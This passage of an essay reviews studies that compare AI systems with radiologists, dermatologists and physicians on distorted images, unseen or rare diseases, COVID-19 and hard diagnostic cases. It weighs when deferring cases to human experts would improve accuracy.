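Makino and colleagues then retrained the networks on filtered images, which should not have helped much if the filter had destroyed information the networks needed. Retraining did not help much with microcalcifications, where the networks still got worse under strong filtering. With soft tissue lesions, the retrained networks distinguished cancers about as well on filtered images as on clear ones. The filter had therefore kept the necessary information, and the original networks had relied on fine detail they did not need.

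Seven radiologists also marked the areas they found most suspicious in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those areas reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks had been using fine detail from parts of the breast the radiologists had not marked.

Makino and colleagues compared each group with its own performance on unfiltered images, because they thought the conditions could never be equal enough to compare the accuracy of radiologists and networks directly. By this measure the radiologists were more robust on soft tissue lesions, but the experiment does not show which group was more accurate at any given level of blur. The sample was also small, as only 30 cases had malignant soft tissue lesions, which gives about 33 readings by radiologists at each filter level.

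After retraining, the networks held up as well as the radiologists on soft tissue lesions and better on microcalcifications. As with distorted photographs of everyday objects, retraining may therefore help more than handing cases to experts when developers know the kind of blur in advance.

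## Whether specialists do better on rare diseases and diseases the model never saw

Developers can retrain a network on blurred mammograms, but they can't train it on a disease for which they have no images. Such diseases are the clearest case for deferring to specialists, because a classifier can't output a diagnosis that isn't on its list. In the largest test on skin lesions, specialists did better than algorithms on these diseases but were still wrong about three quarters of the time.

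### Skin diseases missing from the training data

Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, analysed a contest that the International Skin Imaging Collaboration ran in 2019. Entrants received 25,331 close-up images from Vienna and Barcelona, covering eight kinds of lesion. The 8,238 test images also included other kinds, which the algorithms were supposed to put in a ninth category, "not trained". In the part of the contest that used images alone, 64 teams submitted 129 algorithms.

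Eighteen board-certified dermatologists, who had all used a dermatoscope daily for at least two years, took a version of the same test. They practised on 90 training images, then sorted test images into the nine categories in batches of 30, giving 2,460 answers on 1,269 images. The table shows the percentage of each kind of lesion that they and the algorithms classified correctly.

| Kind of lesion | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
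|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the training data | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| Actinic keratosis | 43 | 44 | 83 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70 | 80 | 91 |
| Benign keratosis | 48 | 37 | 43 |
| Dermatofibroma | 50 | 33 | 73 |
| Melanoma | 62 | 58 | 70 |
| Mole | 56 | 76 | 76 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65 | 31 | 62 |
| Vascular lesion | 83 | 46 | 79 |

On unseen lesions, dermatologists scored 20 points higher than the average algorithm and 25 points higher than the top three. The 95% confidence interval for their score is 17% to 35%, so even its lower end is well above the algorithms' scores.

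According to the paper's abstract, algorithms did better than experts in most categories, but this is true only of the best algorithms. The top three led on five of the eight familiar kinds of lesion, while the average algorithm led on three, one of them by a single point. In batches of 30, the best algorithm averaged 18.95 correct and the dermatologists 15.7. A clinic with that algorithm would lose accuracy by sending every lesion to a dermatologist, but would gain some by sending only the kinds the algorithm wasn't trained on.

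The algorithms did badly on unseen lesions even though their developers knew the test would include them. The winning team added images of healthy skin, warts and cysts to train its algorithm to recognise lesions outside the eight known categories, but it still recognised only 1.6% of the unseen lesions. Other teams let the algorithm reject all eight categories, or measured how evenly it spread its confidence among them. The 25 best algorithms recognised an average of 11% of the unseen lesions, about what random guessing among nine answers would give.

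Their mistakes could also have done harm. The top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of the unseen lesions as malignant, usually as basal cell carcinoma. Most of the unseen lesions were scars or benign inflammatory conditions, many of them pink, as basal cell carcinomas tend to be. If a clinic had biopsied every lesion these algorithms called malignant, nearly half of the patients with unseen conditions would have had a biopsy, usually unnecessarily. The article gives no comparable figure for the dermatologists, so it isn't clear how many of those biopsies would have been prevented by handing the cases to them.

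### What happens to the case after deferral

If a system handed 100 such lesions to these dermatologists, they would classify about 26 correctly, compared with 6 for the average algorithm. That improvement would justify deferral under almost any reasonable estimate of the resources needed to consult them, even though they would still misclassify about 74 of the lesions.

Dermatologists could do better or worse than 26% on cases a model actually defers to them. In the contest, they only had to say that a lesion belonged to none of the eight categories, which is easier than naming the disease. But a dermatologist who receives a flagged image already has a hint that the usual diagnoses don't fit, and the contest's readers mostly failed to notice when they didn't. Examining the patient would probably help too.

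The unseen conditions were new only to the algorithms. Dermatologists regularly see eczema, psoriasis and scars, so judging isolated close-ups probably contributed a lot to their low score. They might do even worse on diseases they rarely see.

Deferral also depends on the system detecting that a lesion is unfamiliar. The published error rates allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a clinic deferred the lesions that a typical top-25 algorithm classified as "not trained". With the mix of lesions that the dermatologists saw, the algorithm would flag about one image in 20, and only about 40% of the flagged images would show a condition absent from its training data. It would fail to flag eight out of nine lesions with such conditions, so they would never reach a dermatologist.

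A model that writes its diagnosis in free text isn't limited to a fixed list of diagnoses, but that doesn't make it accurate. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) gave two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, images of 200 biopsied lesions of common types. Each model named about 42% correctly, while an older network trained on skin images named 62% correctly.

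### Rare and atypical lesions

Even when a disease is among the diagnoses an algorithm can give, the algorithm may miss it if the lesion looks unusual. In the 2019 contest, the top 25 algorithms recognised 83% of pigmented moles but 35% of unpigmented ones, and 71% of pigmented melanomas but 46% of unpigmented ones. Combalia and colleagues did not break down the dermatologists' answers by pigmentation, so these figures show that the algorithms did worse on atypical lesions, but not whether dermatologists would have done better.

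A much larger comparison, *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot and colleagues, 2026), deliberately included rare and atypical lesions. It tested 652 physicians and three AI models on cases from a collection of 1,117. Each case came with at least one ordinary photograph, a dermatoscope image and some facts about the patient and the lesion. Physicians chose one of nine diagnostic categories for each case. Each test had 100 cases, and some physicians took it more than once.

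One model, an early convolutional network, scored 56.7%. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a newer model trained on many kinds of skin images. The version that used only the dermatoscope image scored 72.2%, and the version that also used photographs and patient details scored 66.3%. The experts' advantage depends on which physicians and models are compared, as the table shows.

| Physicians' experience | Accuracy | Advantage over early network | Advantage over PanDerm with patient details | Advantage over PanDerm, image only |
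|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 59.1% | +2.4 points | −7.2 points | −13.1 points |
| Under 3 years | 68.2% | +11.5 points | +1.9 points | −4.0 points |
| Over 10 years | 74.2% | +17.5 points | +7.9 points | +2.0 points |
| All physicians | 65.9% | +9.2 points | −0.4 points | −6.3 points |

The "under 3 years" group probably covers physicians with one to three years of experience. If it had included the beginners, every group would have averaged at least 68.2%, so the overall average could not have been 65.9%. Physicians with three to ten years of experience did about as well as the image-only version of PanDerm.

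The most experienced physicians beat the best model by 2 points on average, which would not justify deferring to them if deferral has to raise the score by at least 3 points. If their scores followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 5.7 points, about 36% of them scored below the model's average.

The abstract gives accuracy only for common and rare lesions combined, and the experts' 2-point lead could come from very different results on the rare ones. If one case in five was rare, experts who matched the model on common lesions would have to be 10 points ahead on rare ones to lead by 2 points overall. If they were 4 points behind on common lesions, they would have to be 26 points ahead on rare ones. If they were 2.5 points ahead on common lesions, they would have no lead on rare ones.

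An earlier test of PanDerm suggests that physicians come closer to the model on a harder mix of cases. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians and PanDerm classified seven familiar kinds of pigmented lesion. PanDerm got 81% right and the clinicians 69%, a lead of 12 points. In the later study, its lead over all physicians was 6.3 points. The two tests used different clinicians and categories, so the comparison is weak evidence that the rare lesions narrowed the gap.

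Many of the cancers missed by both versions of PanDerm seemed to be on the hands or feet, according to researchers quoted in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026). They suspected that public training collections contain too few melanomas from those sites. If further tests confirm the weakness and show that dermatologists do better there, a clinic could send them every lesion on a palm or sole. It would not need a novelty detector, since whoever takes the photograph knows where the lesion is.

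The researchers attributed PanDerm's worse performance with more information to its training photographs, which were close-ups, while the test photographs showed lesions from farther away and in more complicated surroundings. The additional photographs were therefore unfamiliar input, and leaving them out raised accuracy by 6 points without a physician's help.

PanDerm did better than the physicians when the task was only to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Its image-only version had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.65 for the physicians, and correctly cleared 94% of benign lesions, against their 65%, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. The most experienced dermatologists still had the highest sensitivity, meaning they caught the largest share of cancers. The model's figures imply that it caught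 about 70%.

### Which specialist would get the case

Only the physicians with over ten years of experience beat the best model, so the benefit of deferring cases depends on whether they would reach someone with similar experience. That may be unlikely. Combalia and colleagues cite 0.55 dermatologists per 100,000 people in the UK. A system that defers cases to whoever is on duty may send them to a physician in training, who would be less accurate than the model.

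For uncommon conditions, even a board-certified dermatologist may be less accurate than a specialist in that area. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence* reports a test on nail disorders in which residents correctly named 58.3%, board-certified dermatologists 70.8% and nail specialists 85.0%. The four language models in the test averaged 25%. *Publicly Available Large Language Models for Trichoscopy* reports a similar spread for magnified images of the scalp and hair. Residents scored 56.8% and hair specialists 80.3%, counting a case as correct if the right diagnosis appeared among the alternatives.

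These two studies were small, with 17 and 15 dermatologists. But the gap between residents and specialists was 27 points for nails and 24 for hair, larger than the 20-point gap between dermatologists and the average algorithm on unseen lesions. A hospital might gain as much from sending an unusual nail case to the right specialist as from having a dermatologist handle it instead of the model.

In October 2026, 18 hospital trusts in South East England began using DERM, a system that discharges patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist's involvement (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). If such a system mistakes a rare cancer for a harmless lesion, the patient is discharged without seeing a specialist who might have recognised it.

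A disease that doctors rarely see may also be well represented in a model's training data. *Navigating the AI tide*, a review for early-career dermatologists, cites studies in which AI outperformed dermatologists at the early diagnosis of mycosis fungoides, a rare skin lymphoma. According to the review, no controlled trial has compared AI with dermatology residents on rare diseases of this kind.

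### X-rays the software was not built to read

Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, compared 26 radiologists who had recently qualified in the UK system with Smarturgences, a commercial tool made by the French company Milvue. Both were given ten mock examinations, which included cases inside and outside the tool's intended use. Smarturgences' developers had trained it on more than 600,000 X-rays of chests, limbs and joints to find seven kinds of abnormality, including fractures, dislocations and collapsed lungs.

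Each examination had 30 X-rays of any part of the body, about half of them normal. Radiologists had 35 minutes to read them and received no information about the patients. Of the 300 X-rays, 42 showed parts of the body that the tool was not supposed to assess, such as the skull, spine and abdomen. The tool correctly gave no reading for 41 of these, but it reported a possible collapsed lung on a normal X-ray of a child's abdomen.

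| X-rays | Software | Radiologists | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 259 that the software read | 79.5% | 84.8% | +5.3 points |
| All 300, counting no answer as wrong | 68.7% | 85.2% | +16.5 points |

The totals imply that the radiologists were right on about 88% of the 41 X-rays that the software declined. This is a very favourable case for deferral, because the radiologists were well trained to read these kinds of X-rays and the software was not. The X-rays were also easy to detect as unfamiliar, since telling a skull from a foot is much simpler than telling an unfamiliar skin disease from a familiar one.

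If the software had answered "normal" whenever it could not read an X-ray, it would have scored 77.3% overall. Sending those 41 X-rays to an average radiologist would have raised the total to about 81%. Sending all 300 would have raised it to 85%, because the radiologists were also better on the X-rays the software was built to read. Most of the possible gain came from X-rays that no novelty signal would have flagged.

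Two of the X-rays showed body parts the tool could read but abnormalities that were not among its seven. One was a pelvis with Paget's disease, which thickens and enlarges bone. The tool reported the pelvis as normal, while 25 of the 26 radiologists recognised the disease. The other was a defect in the cartilage and bone of an ankle, which the tool and all 26 radiologists missed. Two X-rays prove little, but they show that an expert's chance of success can vary widely among findings absent from a model's list.

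The radiologists also made mistakes on ordinary findings. Twenty of the 300 X-rays were misread by most of the radiologists. The software read ten of those correctly, mainly ones showing broken bones in the hands and feet. The ten examinations were harder than the real one, and the average radiologist passed only four.

### COVID-19, a disease new to everyone

Paget's disease and the skin conditions missing from a contest were new only to the software. When COVID-19 appeared in late 2019, no radiologist had seen a case and no classifier included it as a possible diagnosis. Images from the first months of the pandemic therefore come closer to testing how people and models handle a disease new to both.

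*COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial system trained before the pandemic on about 90,000 chest X-rays, including 6,903 that showed pneumonia. The test used X-rays from 80 patients in South Korea who had caught the virus by March 2020 and 92 patients who had tested negative. Five chest radiologists and five physicians from other specialties looked for signs of pneumonia in the same images. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

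| Reader | AUC for COVID-19 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.714 | 71.3% | 52.2% |
| Chest radiologists | 0.701 | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| Other physicians | 0.584 | 54.3% | 58.9% |

The AI system did about as well as the chest radiologists and clearly better than the other physicians, though it had never seen COVID-19. It could do this because it only had to detect that something was wrong, and COVID-19 often causes a pneumonia that resembles other kinds.

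None of the patients in the comparison group had pneumonia, so neither the doctors nor the AI had to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. The doctors may also have had an advantage over the AI, because Hwang and colleagues collected the X-rays after the fact, and the doctors may have treated many patients with COVID-19 before reading them.

Classifiers built before COVID-19 had no label for it, so they could not distinguish it from other kinds of pneumonia. Some radiologists learned to do this early on. *The use of radiological imaging alongside reverse transcriptase PCR* describes a study in which three Chinese and four American radiologists read chest CT scans from 219 patients with COVID-19 and 205 without it. Five radiologists were right on roughly 79% to 90% of the scans, one on 97% and one on only 53%. The least accurate radiologist correctly ruled out COVID-19 in only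 7% of the patients who did not have it, while the other six did so in at least 93%. Most of these radiologists therefore had a large advantage over an older classifier, which would have identified none of the COVID-19 cases, but one was too inaccurate to be a good choice for consultation.

Another test gave much worse results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A COVID-19 risk score combining chest CT radiomics and clinical characteristics*, asked 130 radiologists in China to tell COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias using CT images alone. Those in Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, were right 41% of the time, and those elsewhere 30%. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and the radiologists spent only about three seconds on each image, so the test is weak evidence of what they could do in practice. The difference between the two groups is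 more informative, because it suggests that a few weeks of contact with a new disease made radiologists better at recognising it.

General experience seems to help as well. *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting* compared an expert radiologist with two residents working together in classifying chest X-rays from 680 patients at a European hospital in February and March 2020. They detected similar shares of the COVID-19 cases, 79.0% for the expert and 75.1% for the residents. But the expert correctly cleared 81.2% of the patients without the disease, compared with only 57.9% for the residents.

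Specialists can also learn from a written description, without thousands of labelled images. Early in the pandemic, the *Radiological Society of North America Expert Consensus Document on Reporting Chest CT* gave radiologists a common way to report the signs of COVID-19. It cites evidence that one sign, hazy patches near the edges of the lungs, distinguished the disease from other viral infections 63% to 80% of the time. A radiologist could use that fact the day they read it, whereas the developers of a conventional classifier would have had to collect images and retrain it.

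Specialists appeared to lose that head start within about a year of COVID-19's discovery, once AI models had been trained to detect the disease. *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection* (Kriza, Amenta and colleagues, 2021) found 12 acceptable studies, all published by January 2021, that compared radiologists with such models. One of the models, from Hong Kong, used images of patients whom hospitals had diagnosed by 2 March 2020. Across the studies' test sets, median sensitivity was 85% for AI and 71.1% for human readers, and specificity was almost the same.

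Their lead was less secure than those figures suggest. Kriza and colleagues had already excluded eight other studies because of a high risk of bias. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models built in the usual way at the time owed most of their performance to accidental features of the images. Developers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, so a network could score well by recognising the collection instead of the disease. Some of these shortcuts also worked on images from outside hospitals, so even an external test could make a poor model look good. A hospital that relied on such a test might have stopped deferring COVID-19 cases to specialists while the specialists were still better.

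## Doctors and language models on hard, rare and altered cases

A general-purpose language model isn't limited to a fixed list of answers, as the image classifiers that missed unseen skin conditions were. Its training text describes most known diseases, including many that a given doctor will never see, so a disease that is rare in a clinic may not be new to the model.

Language models now outperform general physicians by a wide margin on written versions of very hard cases. Doctors did better than the models in several tests that altered familiar questions or required the model to interpret images, but those tests used models from 2024 and 2025.

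### Hard cases and novel cases

A case is hard if few doctors get it right, and novel to a model if the training data contained nothing much like it. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (DoNews, 2026) describes a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. The patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, and the diagnosis was scurvy. Few doctors in rich countries see scurvy, which makes the case hard for them, but medical books have described the disease for centuries, so it is not new to a language model.

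A model's training text can cover such a case in two ways. It may include general material about the disease, which would also help the model with other patients who have it. Or it may include the published case itself, along with the answer, and then the model's success shows little about other patients. Tests based on published cases therefore need some protection against memorisation, though even perfect protection would not show how a model handles a disease that nobody has described.

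### Microsoft's test on very hard cases

In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays five doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses up to three tests per round. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the others for consistency. The group then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

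The researchers built their test from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must ask for everything else. A separate language model with the full case file answers each request. If someone orders a test that isn't in the published case, this model makes up a result that fits the case. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, which hinted to users that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found eight that might be a problem, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

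Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A diagnosis that scores 4 or 5 counts as correct, because it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published diagnosis. Physicians checked a sample of these scores and mostly agreed with the model. Where they disagreed, its score was usually too low.

This design partly addresses Wachter's objection that somebody has to gather the facts before an AI can reason about them, since MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask. But it questioned a program that replied accurately in clinical language, rather than a frightened patient who might forget or misunderstand. The test results also came back in words, and for a scan or a biopsy, a human specialist had already interpreted the image.

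The *Science* paper added a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results for both sets.

| Cases | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard, physicians without references | 22% | 83% | −61 points |
| Very hard, physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% | −47 points |
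| More typical emergency cases | 47% | 80% | −33 points |

The physicians were further behind on the very hard cases than on the typical ones. If experts coped better than models as cases became more unusual, the gap should have narrowed or reversed. However, the two sets differ in more than difficulty. The journal cases come with a thorough investigation and a settled answer, whereas the emergency cases came from a database of hospital visits, where records are usually less complete.

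A hospital that used MAI-DxO and deferred every very hard case to one of these physicians would make about 47 more errors per hundred cases. Deferring a few well-chosen cases could still help. If the physicians' errors were unrelated to the system's, a physician with references would be right and the system wrong on about 6% of cases (0.17 × 0.36), so a perfect selection rule would raise accuracy by about 6 percentage points. The real gain could be smaller, since the cases the system gets wrong may also be harder than average for doctors.

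### The physicians in Microsoft's test

Some of the gap is due to the conditions the physicians worked under. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could take as long as they liked and order any number of tests, but could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. The researchers banned these because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer.

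These physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case and got 19.9% right. The best physician got 41%, while GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, got 49.3% without Microsoft's five roles.

For the 2026 paper, some physicians could use textbooks and the internet, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Scores were 14 points higher with references than without, which suggests that the earlier ban had held doctors back. An estimate based on the first version would have understated what a doctor with an ordinary computer can do, but by far too little to change which side did better.

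The comparison left out specialists, and that matters more for deferral. A family doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist rather than diagnose it alone. Nori and colleagues argue that no single doctor could master the range of diseases in the journal's cases, and ask whether the AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. For deferral, it should be compared with whoever would receive the case. MAI-DxO gets 83% of the cases right, so if consulting a specialist is worthwhile only for a gain of more than 3 percentage points, the specialist would have to get more than 86% of the same cases right.

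Some specialists might manage that within their own field, but the system would have to send each case to the right specialist before anybody knew the diagnosis. The patient with scurvy had weak legs and might have gone to a neurologist. DoNews reports that GPT-5, working on that case without the five roles, concentrated on nerve disorders, ordered several tests for them and missed the scurvy. A neurologist might also concentrate on nerve disorders and miss it.

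The system's accuracy depends more on the underlying model than on the five roles. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026) reports that much of the improvement came from better models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 was right on 78.6% of cases by itself and 81.9% with the standard set of roles. Weaker models gained more from the roles, and the average gain was 11 points. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect the expert advantage more than how it organises the model's work.

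In the 2025 version, the physicians' tests and consultations cost an estimated $2,963 per case, while one setting of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy for about $2,400. These estimates leave out waiting time, discomfort and risk to the patient.

### Whether the models remembered the cases

Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finished designing the system. The models could not have read most of these cases, which appeared after their training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on the new cases as on the 248 older ones, which suggests that it did not succeed mainly by remembering published answers. The physicians in that version answered only the newer cases.

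This protection weakens with newer models. Their training text may include articles from 2024 and 2025, so a case that was new to o3 may not be new to its successors.

A simple calculation shows how much memorisation it would take to produce the 2026 result. Suppose a model has memorised a share s of the cases, gets all of those right, and is right on a share a of the rest. Its total accuracy is then

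s + (1 − s)a.

Suppose MAI-DxO got every memorised case right but was no better than the physicians with references on the rest, scoring 36%. It would need to have memorised about 73% of the cases to score 83% overall. If it had memorised half of the cases, it would still have been right on 66% of the others. Memorisation could have inflated the system's score, but it would have to be very widespread to account for the whole lead.

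A more serious limitation is that every patient in the journal's cases was ill, usually with something unusual. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in a healthy person. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but a hospital would need to know the rate of these false alarms before it stopped deferring cases to doctors.

In another comparison, as in Microsoft's, the model outperformed generalist physicians. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset, according to Medical Economics.

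### Records from a Boston emergency department

A model is less likely to have memorised hospital records than published cases, because the records are private. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used such records in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which *Science* published in April 2026. They tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the charts of 76 emergency patients, according to M3 Global Research.

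The model and two experienced physicians worked from the same limited records that had been available at the time (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). Early in the visit, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for the physicians (Rock-Torcivia, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, 2026). The physicians therefore scored about 12 to 17 points lower than the model, a much smaller gap than in Microsoft's test.

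Adam Rodman, a co-author of the study, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". Earlier successes had come only from curated case studies, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients*.

The sample is too small to be sure of the size of the lead. With 76 patients, a 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way if the model's errors are unrelated to the physicians'. The margin would be narrower if they tended to fail on the same patients, as they probably did. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, youcanknowthings objects that neither was an emergency doctor, and that guessing the final diagnosis isn't really an emergency doctor's job. Emergency doctors first have to identify who is in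 immediate danger, and may reasonably leave the exact diagnosis to the ward.

The physicians also worked from the chart alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating even if nobody has recorded it. The experiment therefore closely matches a deferral system that sends a remote doctor only the written record, but not one that calls a doctor to the patient.

These records were new to the model, so the study shows that its ability extends beyond cases it could have memorised. But most of the patients' conditions may have been familiar to it, and the study doesn't separate ordinary patients from the unusual ones that a novelty signal might flag.

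In another part of the study, which used written teaching cases, the model earned a perfect score for clinical reasoning 98% of the time and attending physicians 35%. Graders gave that score for explaining the diagnosis and the next steps, so a model that writes out every consideration has an advantage over a busy doctor who writes two lines, even when both would treat the patient the same way.

### A thousand comparisons

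These prominent studies are more favourable to language models than the literature as a whole. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Language models did better than humans in 33% of the 1,046 direct comparisons. The result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had.

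The other 67% includes comparisons with no clear winner, so humans did not win all of them. The average also doesn't describe current models, because the review covers studies from before 2023 onwards and about two thirds of the models tested were OpenAI's, many of them now obsolete. At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30, which may be too few to show even a large difference clearly.

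Only 1,048 of the studies, or 23%, used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The other studies used simulated scenarios or examination-style tasks. Those formats let researchers give everyone the same case, but they favour a system that learned medicine from text. The review is therefore a reason not to generalise from Microsoft's result to all clinical work, or from the failures of older systems to the newest ones.

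### Rare diseases

Doctors have the least experience with rare diseases, so the choice of doctors for the comparison matters most there. In *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*, Zhao and colleagues compared a system called DeepRare with five physicians who specialise in rare diseases. DeepRare uses a language model to search the medical literature and databases of known cases, then ranks the possible diagnoses. It put the right disease first in 64.4% of the cases, compared with 54.6% for the physicians, even though the physicians could use search engines.

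The expert advantage here is about −10 points, compared with −47 for the generalists with references in Microsoft's test. The two tests used different cases and systems, so we can't attribute the difference to specialisation alone. But it is consistent with the expectation that comparing AI with generalists overstates its lead over the doctors who ought to receive such cases. The doctors and the AI also received the patients' symptoms as a prepared list, so neither had to identify them.

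Other studies show that general-purpose models recognise many rare diseases without a special system. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested four models on 40 rare diseases of the bones and joints, with one case per disease. ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each identified 36 of the 40, while DeepSeek-V3.2 identified 27. With only 40 cases, a score of 36 (90%) is compatible with a true accuracy of about 77% to 96%. A written case may also present a disease in its typical form, which makes it easier to recognise than in a patient with half the usual signs.

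*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* used the admission records of real patients with rare blood diseases, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the answers. The researchers removed every stated diagnosis but kept the descriptions of scans and tissue samples. They asked seven models for the ten most likely diagnoses, five times for each patient. A list of ten is useful to a doctor who will check it, but including the right diagnosis in a list of ten is much easier than giving it as a single answer. The number of diagnoses counted also changed the result for poor skin photographs, where physicians were ahead on the first diagnosis but behind on the first three.

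Both studies also look at how the models' answers affect physicians' diagnoses, but a deferral system needs the physicians' accuracy without the model's help.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* compared models on common and rare diseases. The odds of a correct final diagnosis were about six times as high for DeepSeek, and nine times as high for Doubao, as for Leftdoctor GPT. For a given rare disease, a doctor could easily be a better choice than one of these models and a worse choice than another.

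### Familiar questions made unfamiliar

Researchers can also alter a question so that a memorised answer or habitual line of reasoning no longer works. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test with "None of the other answers". The medical facts stayed the same, but a model could no longer succeed by recognising the expected answer. All six models did worse on the 68 questions that still made sense after the change. The drop in accuracy ranged from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, to about 38 for Llama 3.3.

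The experiment is good evidence that some models relied on familiar patterns of question and answer, but it isn't evidence that doctors handle altered cases better, because no doctors took the altered test. They might also have scored lower on it than on the original, since rejecting every option takes more confidence than recognising a right one. Real patients don't come with a list of options, so the weakness may matter less when a model writes its own diagnosis.

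Kim and colleagues tested doctors as well as language models in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025). They wrote 100 questions that exploit the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a familiar solution even when a detail rules it out. For instance, a question might describe textbook signs that call for a certain test, then mention a fact that makes the test pointless. Physicians averaged 66%, while most models scored below 50%.

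This result is closer to Meehl's broken leg than anything in Microsoft's study, because one fact overturns the usual prediction. The doctors were better at acting on that fact. But Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to expose a weakness they expected in the models, much as Ollikka and colleagues chose poses that a neural network had failed to recognise. Questions written to exploit doctors' habits could well have favoured the models. The physicians' lead shows that there are cases of this kind that doctors handle better, but not how often they occur among the patients a system would flag.

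Because the questions were newly written, the models could not have memorised them. Later models may have trained on the published questions and answers, so a higher score from a newer model could reflect either more flexible reasoning or familiarity with the test.

Script concordance tests measure how people revise a judgement. Test-takers read a short scenario and a possible diagnosis, then get one new fact and rate whether it makes the diagnosis more or less likely, usually on a five-point scale. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions. An answer earns full credit if it was the panel's most common choice and partial credit if fewer panel members chose it.

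McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, gave 750 such questions to ten language models and compared them with medical students, residents and fully qualified physicians. The best model, o3, scored 67.8%. The models did as well as students on several of the tests, but not as well as senior residents or fully qualified physicians. Most of the questions came from unpublished collections, so memorisation is unlikely to have helped the models much.

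The scoring favours experienced doctors because it rewards agreement with other experienced doctors. If a new fact should change the diagnosis less than most doctors believe, a model that weighs it correctly loses marks. The test is most informative when the panel is known to be right, but a panel's shared habits are least reliable for unfamiliar diseases. The result is still hard to dismiss entirely, because a model that overreacts to irrelevant details would also score badly, and that fault could matter a great deal with an atypical patient.

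### Radiology's Last Exam

Written cases do not require a model to interpret images, which was still a weakness in 2025. In September of that year, Datta and colleagues introduced Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 difficult scans and X-rays. The person or model must name a single diagnosis for each case without a list of options. The researchers kept the cases private so that developers could not train models on them.

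The table includes a later result for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. The last two columns give the doctors' accuracy minus the model's.

| Model | Accuracy | Qualified radiologists (83%) | Trainees (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | +53 points | +15 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | +32 points | −6 points |

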